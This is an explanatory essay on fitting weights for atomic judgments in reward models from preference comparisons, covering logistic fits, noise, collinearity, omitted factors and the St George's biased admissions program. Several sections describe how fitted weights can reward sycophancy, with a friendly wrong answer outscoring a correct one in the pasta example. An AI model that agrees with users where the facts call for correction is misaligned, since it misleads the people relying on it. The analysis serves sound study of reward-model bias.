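# Learning the weights of atomic judgments from preference data, and which values the fit brings back

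## Atomic judgments, weights and preference comparisons

Developers of language models have to score far more text than any team of people could read. They use the scores to compare models, to pick the best of several drafts, and to train models. In training, a reward model scores responses, and another model learns to write responses that score higher. Most reward models learn from holistic comparisons, in which a person or a language model picks the better of two whole responses to the same prompt without saying how much accuracy, tone or length counted.

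Another design splits the evaluation into narrow questions, such as whether a response is factually correct or contains an apology. The developer writes the questions and gets an answer to each, called an atomic judgment. The developer then adds up the judgments, using weights that set how much each one counts in the total.

### One prompt, two rankings

Suppose a user cooking pasta at 3,000 metres reads "ten minutes" on the packet and asks the assistant to confirm that this is long enough. Response A says no, because water boils at about 90 °C at that height and the pasta needs longer. Response B says yes and wishes the user a lovely evening in the mountains. Four atomic judgments, each scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, describe the pair.

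| Atomic judgment | A | B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually correct | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gives a reason | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Friendly tone | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Agrees with the user | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total for A | | | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Total for B | | | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A scores higher under the first weights and B under the second, though the atomic judgments are the same. Two people could agree on every 1 and 0 in the table and still train their models toward opposite responses.

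A weighted sum also lets a strength offset a fault. Under the second weights, a friendly tone adds 0.3 and correctness only 0.2, so a friendly wrong answer scores higher than a curt correct one if nothing else differs. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for combining many national statistics into one score, points out that people usually think of weights as measures of importance, but in a sum they determine how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another.

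### Why split an evaluator

*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes its approach as divide and conquer. It replaces the broad question "is this text preferable?" with narrower ones, such as "is this text easy to read?" and "is this text informative?", which are easier for a language model to answer and for a human overseer to check.

There is decent evidence that people seem more consistent when judging yes-or-no criteria than when choosing between whole responses. In *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, human annotators who marked whether responses met yes-or-no criteria reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two responses to their own past queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs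 again three days later. They picked the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The gap between the two figures is only suggestive, because the tasks differ and the first figure measures agreement between people while the second measures people's agreement with themselves.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. In it, 21 judge models (language models asked to score or compare outputs) chose between paired responses and also compared each pair on 87 separate attributes. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This average slightly overstates agreement on the narrow questions, because it excludes two judges with a severe position bias and every comparison on which a judge changed its answer when the responses swapped places. Agreement also varied by attribute. On pairs where the judges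 picked different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time but on factual accuracy only 64.2%, where chance would give 50%. Disagreements about facts are presumably one reason those judges picked different winners, but a narrow question such as whether a response is correct can also be hard to answer.

The other reason for the split is to separate facts from values. Whether a response contains an apology is more or less a matter of fact, but how much the apology should count is a choice about what one wants from an assistant, and a single overall verdict hides that choice. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that a pairwise comparison collapses all the criteria into one choice, while a rubric (a written list of criteria with weights) keeps them apart. Once the weights are written down, people can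 object to them. Cao and colleagues show that judges can disagree about weights even when they agree about attributes. In cases where two judges had at least 20 clear attribute comparisons in common and agreed on every one, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

### Three sources of weights

People can set the weights by hand, as in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, where each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The scorer adds the points of every criterion a response meets, divides by the total positive points available, and clips the result to between 0 and 1 (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). For example, a rubric might have two criteria worth +10 and +5, and a third worth −8 for a harmful suggestion. A response that meets the first and third gets 2 out of 15, or about 0.13, compared with 0.67 if it met only the first. A language model can also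 set the weights. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask a model which of two criteria matters more for a given prompt, repeat this for every pair of criteria, and compute weights from the answers, without using any comparisons between responses.

Weighting every atomic judgment equally is the common default, but it is still a choice of weights. As the OECD handbook puts it, equal weighting "does not mean 'no weights'". In the pasta example, equal weights produce a tie, 0.5 to 0.5, but only because the table counts agreement with the user as a merit. If agreement counted as a fault, A would win by 0.5 to 0. Yang and colleagues give a case in which equal weights rank a wrong answer about the capital of France above the right one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. In another of their cases, a response gets credit three times for the same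 recommendation because three criteria overlap.

Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study judge models that return a graded score for each criterion instead of a yes or no. For each criterion, they take the average score of responses that truly meet it and subtract the average score of those that do not. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by this gap. If the gap is 30 points for one criterion and 10 for another, equal weights give the first three times the influence of the second.

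A statistical procedure can fit weights to data by searching for those whose totals best reproduce existing comparisons or ratings. Fan and colleagues compared equal weights, official weights and fitted weights on one benchmark, in ten combinations of judge model and scoring method, and counted how often the totals put a whole group of responses in the right order. Compared with equal weights, the benchmark's official weights did worse in four combinations and no better in two, while fitted weights did better in nine. They add that fitting needs labelled data and tends to overfit. The benchmark defines the right order by the number of criteria each response truly meets, so its target counts every criterion equally. The fitted weights were therefore compensating for a judge that was more reliable on some criteria than others, and the result is little evidence of whether fitting can identify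 which criteria deserve to count.

### The logistic model

Nearly all fits to pairwise choices use one formula, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model or, in this form, as logistic regression:

P(A ≻ B) = σ( w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K ), where d_k = s_k(A) − s_k(B) and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P(A ≻ B) is the probability that the evaluator prefers response A to response B. K is the number of atomic judgments, and s_k(A) is the score of A on judgment k. The difference d_k is positive when A scores higher than B on judgment k, and zero when they score the same. The procedure has to find the weight w_k. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, giving 0.5 at zero, about 0.88 at 2 and about 0.12 at −2.

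The pasta pair has a weighted difference of 0.4 under the first weights, so the probability of choosing A is about 60%. Multiplying all four weights by five raises the difference to 2 and the probability to 88%, but doesn't change the ranking of responses. Fitted weights therefore need not sum to one, and their overall size reflects how reliably the choices follow the scores.

The analyst fits the model by finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, usually by minimising the sum of −log P over those choices. Analysts often add two refinements. Go and colleagues rescale every score to mean 0 and variance 1 before fitting, so that each weight refers to a change of one standard deviation in its property's score rather than to an arbitrary unit. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which keeps them near zero unless the data support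 larger values. This helps when data are scarce, and the paper had only 291 clear preferences for fitting twelve weights. Its fitted model correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices of people whose data it had not used, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the pairs directly.

An ordinary reward model uses the same formula, with a large neural network in place of the weighted sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns that using the formula does not imply that human values are "literally scalar or logistic". The formula is a convenient approximation to a messy process.

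Once the weights are fitted, the reward model no longer needs comparisons. It scores a single response y as w₁s₁(y) + … + w_K s_K(y). A developer can draw n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n, or run reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Either method applies the weights to prompts that no evaluator saw, so if friendliness has a positive weight, the developer selects for friendliness on every prompt.

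### The worry

Splitting an evaluation into atomic judgments and weights was meant to separate what a response is like from how much each property should count. If the weights are fitted to holistic comparisons, those comparisons again determine how much each property counts, even though the weighing behind them was never made explicit. Weights that reproduce the comparisons well will also reproduce any bias in them.

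Suppose raters saw a hundred pairs like the pasta pair and chose B in sixty. They may not have known about boiling points, or they may have liked the cheerful tone, but the record of their choices is the same either way. To match it, the formula must give A a probability of 0.4, which requires a weighted difference of ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. The weights on friendly tone and agreement must together exceed those on correctness and giving a reason by about 0.41, though a single kind of pair cannot determine the four weights separately. The atomic judgment still correctly records that B is wrong, but the weighted total is higher for B. The fitted weights now favor sycophancy, which is agreement with a user where the facts call for correction.

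*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a preference label does not show which property decided the choice. If many of the preferred responses in a data set share a polite tone, the fit may raise the weight on politeness for all prompts, including those where politeness is irrelevant.

According to the OECD handbook, "weights are essentially value judgements", whatever the method used to set them. This is easy to miss with a fitted weight because it looks like a measurement. A committee that announced "friendliness counts for more than accuracy" would have to defend itself, but people don't ask for the same defense of a coefficient of 0.31 in a regression table. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about pooled comparisons, which in its words do not recover "a neutral 'human preference'". The score depends on who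 compared what and on how the analyst fitted it. Cao and colleagues found that more verbose responses tended to win in one of their data sets, Nectar, and to lose in another, PPE Best-of-K, so a fitted weight for verbosity could easily be positive or negative depending on the data set.

### The case for fitting

Defenders of fitting can accept nearly all of that and draw the opposite conclusion. People are poor at stating weights. The OECD handbook describes a method in which experts divide a budget of points among indicators, and reports that the task can cause "serious cognitive stress" when there are more than ten or twelve indicators. Choices between real responses show the trade-offs people make, which may differ from those they would write in a policy document, and any difference is worth knowing about.

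A fitted weight can also be inspected. An ordinary reward model trained on the sixty votes for B would learn the same preference for agreement, but its parameters would not show this directly. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses this advantage to study seven preference data sets. The researchers trained a small network to find recurring differences between paired responses and had a language model describe each difference in plain words. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each difference affected which response was chosen, controlling for length. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two models, Markdown formatting raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points and refusing the request lowered it by 31. The votes against refusals often favoured toxic content. The researchers then relabelled the harmful examples,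 which improved results on a safety test by 37% with no loss in general performance.

This result strongly supports the defenders, with some limits. Movva and colleagues say that their features correlate with the choices and may not cause them, though they add that a model can learn a feature either way. Their readable features also captured, on average, only 67% of a black-box reward model's gain over chance in predicting choices, so a good part of what influenced the voters remains unnamed and unweighted. Cao and colleagues, whose fits for one judge model, Gemma-3-27B, put more weight on empathy than on correctness, similarly caution that the weights describe how a judge behaves, not how it computes its verdict.

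The two sides disagree mainly about what happens after the weights are fitted, and less about what the weights contain. In the LMArena case, somebody read the coefficients, disliked one, and went back to change the data. If a developer passes the coefficients straight to a reward model, nobody has made that check, and the defence is much weaker. Even a careful check is useful only if the coefficients mean something. There are therefore two questions to ask about any set of fitted weights. The first is what they picked up from the comparisons, including things their makers would not have endorsed. The second is whether the data could determine the weights, or whether quite different ones would have explained the same choices equally well.

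## A constructed example: what comparisons can and cannot reveal about weights

With an invented rater, we can check directly whether a fit has found the true weights, which we can't observe in a real rater. We choose the weights, work out which responses the rater would pick, fit the logistic model to those picks, and compare the fitted weights with the ones we chose.

The invented rater values each response at a weighted sum of its properties plus a random amount, and picks the response with the higher value. *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), a textbook, derives the logistic formula this way, splitting value into a part the researcher can describe and a part they treat as random. The formula therefore suits this rater better than it will suit any real one. For simplicity, assume that the difference between the two responses in a pair is roughly normal on every property,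 with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a property has a weight of 1, a lead of one standard deviation on it then adds 1 to the weighted difference.

### What the fit has to match

Write yᵢ = 1 if the rater picked response A in pair i and 0 if not, and pᵢ for the probability of A under the model. At the best-fitting weights, no small change in any weight makes the recorded choices more probable. Setting the derivative to zero gives one equation for each atomic judgment k:

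Σᵢ yᵢ dᵢₖ = Σᵢ pᵢ dᵢₖ

The left side adds up the differences over the pairs where the rater picked A. The right side uses the model's probabilities instead of the picks. Doubling both sides and subtracting the sum of all the differences turns this into a statement about averages: on each judgment, chosen responses exceed rejected ones by the same average amount in the data and in the model's predictions. If chosen responses are 0.2 standard deviations friendlier than rejected ones, the fitted model also expects a friendliness gap of exactly 0.2. (A penalty on large weights loosens the match a little, leaving a gap in proportion to each weight.)

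For a given set of pairs, the choices affect the weights only through these averages, one per judgment. Two raters who choose for different reasons get the same weights if their averages are the same. This is also why a fit reproduces any bias in the labels.

Real labels do favor certain surface features. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that predictors using only the surface form of two responses reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public data sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. Some of that agreement may reflect real differences in quality, since better answers can also be longer or better laid out, but the fit does not separate this from a preference for surface form itself.

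But even if the comparisons favor friendly responses, the fit may not put a positive weight on friendliness. If the friendly responses are also the accurate ones, a weight on accuracy alone could explain the whole gap. The weights depend on which judgments the analyst included, how well they were scored and how they correlate.

### Noise shrinks every weight

Suppose a rater gives accuracy a weight of 1.0 and tone a weight of 0.5. When two responses have equal tone, one that is a standard deviation higher on accuracy wins 73% of the time. If the random part of the rater's choices doubles, as if the rater were tired, but the rater's values stay the same, that response wins 62% of the time, and the fit gives weights of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 for tone.

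It is impossible to tell from choices alone whether a rater cares half as much about everything or chooses twice as erratically. The choices reveal only the ratio between the weights, which is two to one here. An accuracy weight of 0.5 in one data set and 1.0 in another is therefore no evidence that the raters disagree about accuracy.

Real choices are quite noisy. If all pairs were equally hard and repeated picks were independent, the 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would mean choosing the favoured response 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), which corresponds to a weighted difference of about 1.4.

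Economists estimate what people would pay for something by dividing the weight on that thing by the weight on price. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) show that the standard error of this ratio is undefined, because the estimate always leaves some chance that the true price weight is arbitrarily close to zero. Other specialists dispute how much this matters, but either way it is safer to divide by a weight that is many standard errors from zero.

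### Judgments that rise and fall together

Suppose the rater gives 0.5 to accuracy and 0.5 to thoroughness, and the two correlate at 0.9 across pairs. Most pairs then have one response that leads on both, which tells the analyst that at least one of the two matters but little about which. This is collinearity. Compared with uncorrelated judgments, the variance of each fitted weight grows by roughly

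1 / (1 − r²) = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

so its standard error is about 2.3 times as large. Very different weights also predict the choices almost equally well:

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on thoroughness | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0.5 (true) | 67.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 67.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 67.0% |

A developer who read the weights as 0.8 and 0.2 would conclude that this rater mostly wants accuracy, and one who read them as 0.2 and 0.8 would conclude the reverse. Both sets of weights predict the rater's choices equally well, and the true weights predict them only slightly better.

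With 291 comparisons, as in the memory study, the standard error would be about 0.16 for the sum of the two weights and about 0.57 for their difference. The lopsided weights in the table differ by 0.6, so a fit could easily produce them by chance. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.10. Collinearity therefore causes a sampling error that more data of the same kind can fix, though it takes many more comparisons.

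Penalties are an easier remedy but a more dubious one. Among weights with the same sum, a penalty on squared weights is lowest for an even split (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, against 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). In this example, the even split is correct. If the rater had cared only about accuracy, the penalty would still have pulled the fit toward an even split, and the resulting stability would have come from the penalty rather than the rater's choices.

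The table shows how bad this is in practice, using correlations from four studies. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, had former consultants score 210 reports by AI research agents on five criteria. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, collected sub-scores for student essays from twelve judge models and compared them with trained human raters' sub-scores on other essays. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judge models, all now old, compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, used narrower judgments, writing short science answers and a checklist of ten separate claims for each question. The last column applies the formula above to two judgments with the given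 correlation.

| Source | Judgments | Correlation | Growth in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Ten narrow claims, true verdicts | 0.10 on average | 1.01 |
| Asthana and colleagues | Five criteria, human experts | 0.45 to 0.74 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Sunkavalli | Essay sub-scores, trained raters | 0.54 to 0.74 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Sunkavalli | Essay sub-scores, judge models | 0.48 to 0.79 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| Feuer and colleagues | Five criteria, judge models | Above 0.93 for most pairs | Above 7 |

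The figure for Zhu is low partly because each answer contained a random subset of the claims. The consulting figures are probably closer to what a careful rubric achieves. An expert had already reviewed the consulting criteria to remove overlaps, yet the scores for correct data and correct execution still correlated at 0.74. Correct data and good formatting were the least correlated pair, at 0.45. Asthana and colleagues conclude that the five criteria measure two or three underlying things. If differences between reports correlate as the scores do, the published correlations imply that a regression on all five criteria would estimate the weight on execution with about 2.9 times the variance it would have if the criteria were uncorrelated. Roughly three times as much data would make up for this. The correlations in Feuer and colleagues would make separate weights much harder to estimate.

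Criteria correlate for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. One is that good responses tend to be good in many ways at once. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) fitted a single overall quality score to each response and found that it accounted for 72.8% to 85.3% of the dependence between pairs of yes-or-no verdicts. The remaining dependence was concentrated in criteria with similar wording, which a developer can merge or rewrite.

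A judge may also let one general impression influence every sub-score, which is known as the halo effect. Sunkavalli warns that raw correlations like those in the table mostly reflect real links between abilities, so they don't prove a halo. The typical correlation among six cheaper judges was 0.31 after removing what a statistical model of essay quality and judge severity could explain. It fell to 0.16 when judges scored each dimension in a separate call. Anyone fitting weights should probably use separate calls.

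When weights are set by hand, overlapping criteria give repeated credit for the same thing, which Yang and colleagues complain about, whereas fitting makes those criteria share one weight. Two training methods try to limit the repetition. *MatrixReward* (2026) gives less weight to a criterion whose scores on the current drafts correlate with those of other criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out criteria at random during training, and drops similarly worded ones together. If three criteria repeated one requirement and each dropped out independently with probability 0.3, the requirement would disappear only 2.7% of the time. Neither method determines how much the requirement should count.

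### A factor nobody scored

Now suppose the rater's weights are 1.0 on accuracy, 0.8 on agreement with the user and 0 on detail. The analyst scores accuracy and detail but has not thought of agreement. In these responses, agreement correlates 0.5 with detail, perhaps because the model that wrote them gives more detail when it agrees with the user than when it disagrees. Accuracy correlates with neither agreement nor detail.

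The arithmetic is simplest if one pretends to observe the rater's value directly and fits it by ordinary linear regression:

value = 1.0 × accuracy + 0.8 × agreement + noise

Since every property has a standard deviation of 1, the best linear prediction of agreement from detail is 0.5 × detail. Call what is left over u, which is uncorrelated with detail. Substituting gives

value = 1.0 × accuracy + 0.8 × (0.5 × detail + u) + noise
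= 1.0 × accuracy + 0.4 × detail + (0.8u + noise)

The regression gives detail a weight of 0.4, though the rater does not care about detail. In a logistic fit, 0.8u acts as extra noise, which shrinks both weights by about 7%, to 0.93 and 0.37, and leaves their ratio unchanged.

More comparisons of the same kind would make the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion. With 10,000 of them, the standard error on the weight for detail would be about 0.02, and a preference that doesn't exist would appear highly significant. Held-out tests would not reveal the error, because detail does help predict choices as long as new responses come from the same source. If the responses came from a model whose detailed answers tended to contradict the user (a correlation of −0.5), the same rater would appear to dislike detail, with an estimated weight of −0.4.

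If a developer used these weights for best-of-n selection, the selection would favour detailed drafts even where the extra detail came with no agreement and did not make the rater prefer them. Leaving agreement off the list also does not keep it out of the score, because the weight on detail includes some of its influence.

Omitted factors are likely in real evaluators. Feuer and colleagues collected an overall verdict and the five criterion scores from each judge model, then regressed the verdicts on the scores. The criteria left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off, even when the regression included squares and products of the scores. Some of that must be noise, but these judges had just produced the scores they were supposed to weigh, and it would be surprising if nothing outside the five criteria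 affected their verdicts.

### A score with errors in it

Measurement error can keep comparisons from revealing a rater's weights, even when the analyst measures everything that matters. Suppose the rater cares only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and judges it perfectly. The analyst's scorer measures accuracy with a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variance in its scores comes from true accuracy and the rest from random error. True accuracy correlates 0.5 with fluency, which the scorer measures without error.

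True accuracy has variance 1, so the recorded scores have variance 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67. Because the error is random, it leaves their covariance with the rater's value at 1 and their covariance with fluency at 0.5. A linear fit has to reproduce the covariance of the rater's value with each recorded score, much as the logistic fit has to reproduce average differences. That gives two equations in the two weights:

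1 = 1.67 × w(accuracy) + 0.5 × w(fluency)
0.5 = 0.5 × w(accuracy) + 1 × w(fluency)

The regression gives weights of about 0.53 for accuracy and 0.24 for fluency. Rescaling the recorded scores to a standard deviation of 1, as Go and colleagues do, raises the 0.53 to 0.68 and doesn't change the 0.24. The rater is indifferent to fluency, but it gets a weight because it helps predict the part of true accuracy that the scorer missed. In general, with reliability λ and correlation ρ, the weights are λ(1 − ρ²)/(1 − λρ²) for accuracy and ρ(1 − λ)/(1 − λρ²) for fluency. The false weight on fluency is zero only if the scores are perfect or the correlation is zero.

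This bias shifts weight from properties that are hard to score, such as truth, to properties that are easy to score, such as length or formatting. A developer could read the result as evidence that raters are shallow when the scorer's errors caused it.

A reliability of 0.6 looks pessimistic for narrow factual checks. In Zhu's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.72% of its checklist verdicts wrong, and its totals correlated 0.921 with the true totals, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.85 if the errors behave randomly. The errors weren't quite random, since the judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. The disagreements over factual accuracy in *JudgeProfile* suggest that reliability is lower for broader questions.

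Reliability also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Zhu varied only that difference, holding a simulated judge's error rate at 4.72%, and KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient based on how consistently checklist items rank responses, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. KR-20 isn't the same quantity as λ, but λ also falls when the responses differ less and the scorer's errors stay the same size. This can happen when a data set pairs two drafts by the same model, since their accuracy may differ little. Halving the true variance in the example lowers the reliability from 0.6 to 0.43, and putting 0.43 into the formulas gives 0.36 for accuracy and 0.32 for fluency. The fit now makes a rater who cares only about accuracy appear to care about the two almost equally.

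Again, extra comparisons only make the wrong answer more precise. Better scores help. Averaging four scorers with independent errors would raise the reliability from 0.6 to 0.86 and reduce the weight on fluency to 0.09. Asking one judge model four times is a poor substitute. Sunkavalli found that repeated calls made a judge's essay scores more stable but not more accurate. An analyst who knows the reliability can also solve the equations for the true weights. All this assumes that the errors are unrelated to fluency. If a scorer mistakes fluent answers for accurate ones, its atomic judgments are biased, and averaging will not remove the bias.

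### Changing one property at a time

Much of this trouble comes from properties that vary together in natural responses, so the obvious remedy is to vary them separately. An editor can add detail to a response without changing its accuracy or its agreement with the user, then show the rater both versions. The rater, who has no interest in detail, picks each version half the time, so detail no longer gets the false weight of 0.4. This works even if the editor never suspected that agreement mattered, as long as the edit left it unchanged. That is a great advantage over adding more judgments to the regression, which helps only with factors somebody has thought of.

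The same method works on the false weight for fluency. If an edit polishes the prose without altering any claim, both versions are equally accurate, and a rater who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either. The weight on accuracy itself still comes out too small if the scorer is unreliable. When judgments are collinear, edits supply the pairs that natural data lack, in which one judgment changes and the other doesn't. A modest number of pairs is enough. If the true weight on detail were 0.4, a version with one standard deviation more detail would win about 60% of the time, and with 400 edited pairs that rate would be four standard errors from an even split.

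Chen and colleagues test judge models with minimal edits, and require a valid judge to meet two conditions. It must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality being judged unchanged, and change its verdict when an edit alters that quality. The second condition matters because a judge that ignored the responses altogether would pass the first.

In practice it is hard to change only one thing about a response. Added detail makes it longer and brings in new claims, some of which may be false. The comparison then measures the combined effect of detail, length and any new errors, so their weights are still hard to separate, though fewer features are involved. The result also applies only to the edits that were tested, since a rater who likes a second example may dislike a sixth.

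### Values or mistakes

Suppose the editing goes perfectly, and raters still prefer the more fluent of two equally accurate answers. Ana perceives accuracy correctly and gives it a weight of 1 and fluency a weight of 0.4. Ben cares only about accuracy, but he overestimates it by 0.4 for every standard deviation of fluency. Both choose on the basis of accuracy + 0.4 × fluency, so they make the same choices, up to noise, on every natural pair and every edited one.

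A weight of 0.4 on fluency correctly describes how both Ana and Ben choose, but it reflects only what Ana wants. Ben would be annoyed to learn that a developer had trained a model to be persuasive because of his choices. The weight can misrepresent what he wants because the fitting calculation doesn't include the reasons for a choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which states what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and errors. They assume an observer sees only the actions, and show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. For example, the planner could ignore the reward and output the behaviour directly. The result holds even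 if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would not help.

Simplicity does not single out the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and they consider three absurd explanations. In the first, the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. In the second, the person wants exactly whatever they happen to do and is perfectly rational. In the third, the person wants the opposite and is perfectly irrational. All three are about as short as any explanation can be, because every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and each of these adds only a line or two to that. Reversing the sign of both the wants and the planner, which turns wants into actions, also adds very little length,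 so a reasonable account of a person and its exact negative are about equally simple.

The claim that the reasonable account is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. The reasonable account would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but less firmly established than the other half of the paper.

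Their poker example is closer to the case of Ana and Ben. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with two particular cards, though he has been betting as if he had them. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or perhaps because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and his confidence convinces her that he has the cards. The two motives are exact opposites, but they lead to the same move.

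The theorem matters even though no analyst would propose that a rater wants nothing or is perfectly perverse. The logistic model rules out such readings by assuming that raters are more likely to pick the response they value more, which is a strong assumption about the planner. The model treats everything systematic in the choices as preference and only the random part as error, so Ben's mistake becomes a value by definition. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they argue that observation alone can never supply them. People make these assumptions about each other all the time and often agree, which is the hopeful part of the argument.

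For Ana and Ben, it is enough to assume that choices made with the facts are a better guide to what people want than choices made without them. If each of them sees a trusted fact-check along with the two answers, Ben's preference for fluency disappears and Ana's remains. Raters of the pasta answers could likewise learn the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres before they vote. Another option is to ask raters directly what they value, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

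An analyst can also assume that some influences are never values. If raters favour whichever response appears first, the analyst can include position in the regression and then leave its weight out of the score. Hardly anyone would object to that, but people would disagree about leaving out the weight on friendliness, which requires the same kind of assumption.

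## Admissions: scoring rules fitted to selectors' decisions

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a computer program to sort applications. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that the school had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. It interviewed roughly a quarter of them and offered places to about 70% of those it interviewed, so most of the applicants it rejected were turned down on their written applications alone. Franglen was one of the selectors who read these applications. He wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between selectors' decisions.

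### How the program got its weights

The Commission for Racial Equality, a British public body with powers under the Race Relations Act, later investigated the program. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) quotes its report. Franglen watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program so that it "aimed to mimic the judgements of the selectors".

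Lowry and Macpherson report that by 1979 the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* gives 90–95% as the share of cases in which the program and the panel agreed, which is a different measure. Lowry and Macpherson's version is probably more reliable because they wrote within weeks of the Commission's report. From 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

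None of these accounts mentions a regression. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) calls the old admission files "training data", which makes the process sound more automatic than it probably was. But adjusting weights by hand until the scores agree with a panel is still a fit, with the same target as a regression. If the panel graded women and applicants with foreign names lower than their other details would predict, a program that didn't penalize them would match the panel less well.

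Franglen's program penalized applicants for both race and sex. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name took 15 points off an applicant's score, according to IEEE Spectrum, and being a woman took off 3 on average. Lowry and Macpherson estimated that up to 60 applicants a year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or race. Sixty is equivalent to 12% of the about 500 interviews the school held each year.

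They stress that the program added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The school's administrators had taken the program's close match with the panel's grades as proof that it could replace the panel. That test could not have exposed the panel's bias, because it used the panel's own grades as the standard.

### How the bias came to light

People inside the school could have read the weights for years, and some did. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (2020), Joe Collier, who was a senior lecturer at the school, writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 a junior administrator, William Evans, complained that the program discriminated, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. According to IEEE Spectrum, an internal review found the rules about names and birthplaces,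 and Franglen defended them, saying they came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference.

In November 1986 Collier passed an office where Evans was entering applications and saw that the screen asked for sex and ethnicity. He asked Evans to enter a half-finished application as male and Caucasian. The score was 19, low enough for an interview. Evans then entered the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties combined, as reported by IEEE Spectrum.

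Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission the next day. The Commission's report, published on 25 February 1988, found that the school had discriminated illegally. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). Three applicants the school had previously rejected received offers.

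Collier ran the edit experiment from the constructed example on a program instead of a rater. The program had no random part, so a single application was enough. He could hardly have run it on the panel, because its members would have remembered the application and could have given some other reason for the second grade.

The Commission could prove a case only against St George's, the school with the written rule, though others may well have been worse. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, and Lowry and Macpherson say that St George's had a better record than most London schools. Burke and Collier had already published accusations of discrimination against several of the others. But the share of minority students proves little without the share among applicants, which nobody had recorded.

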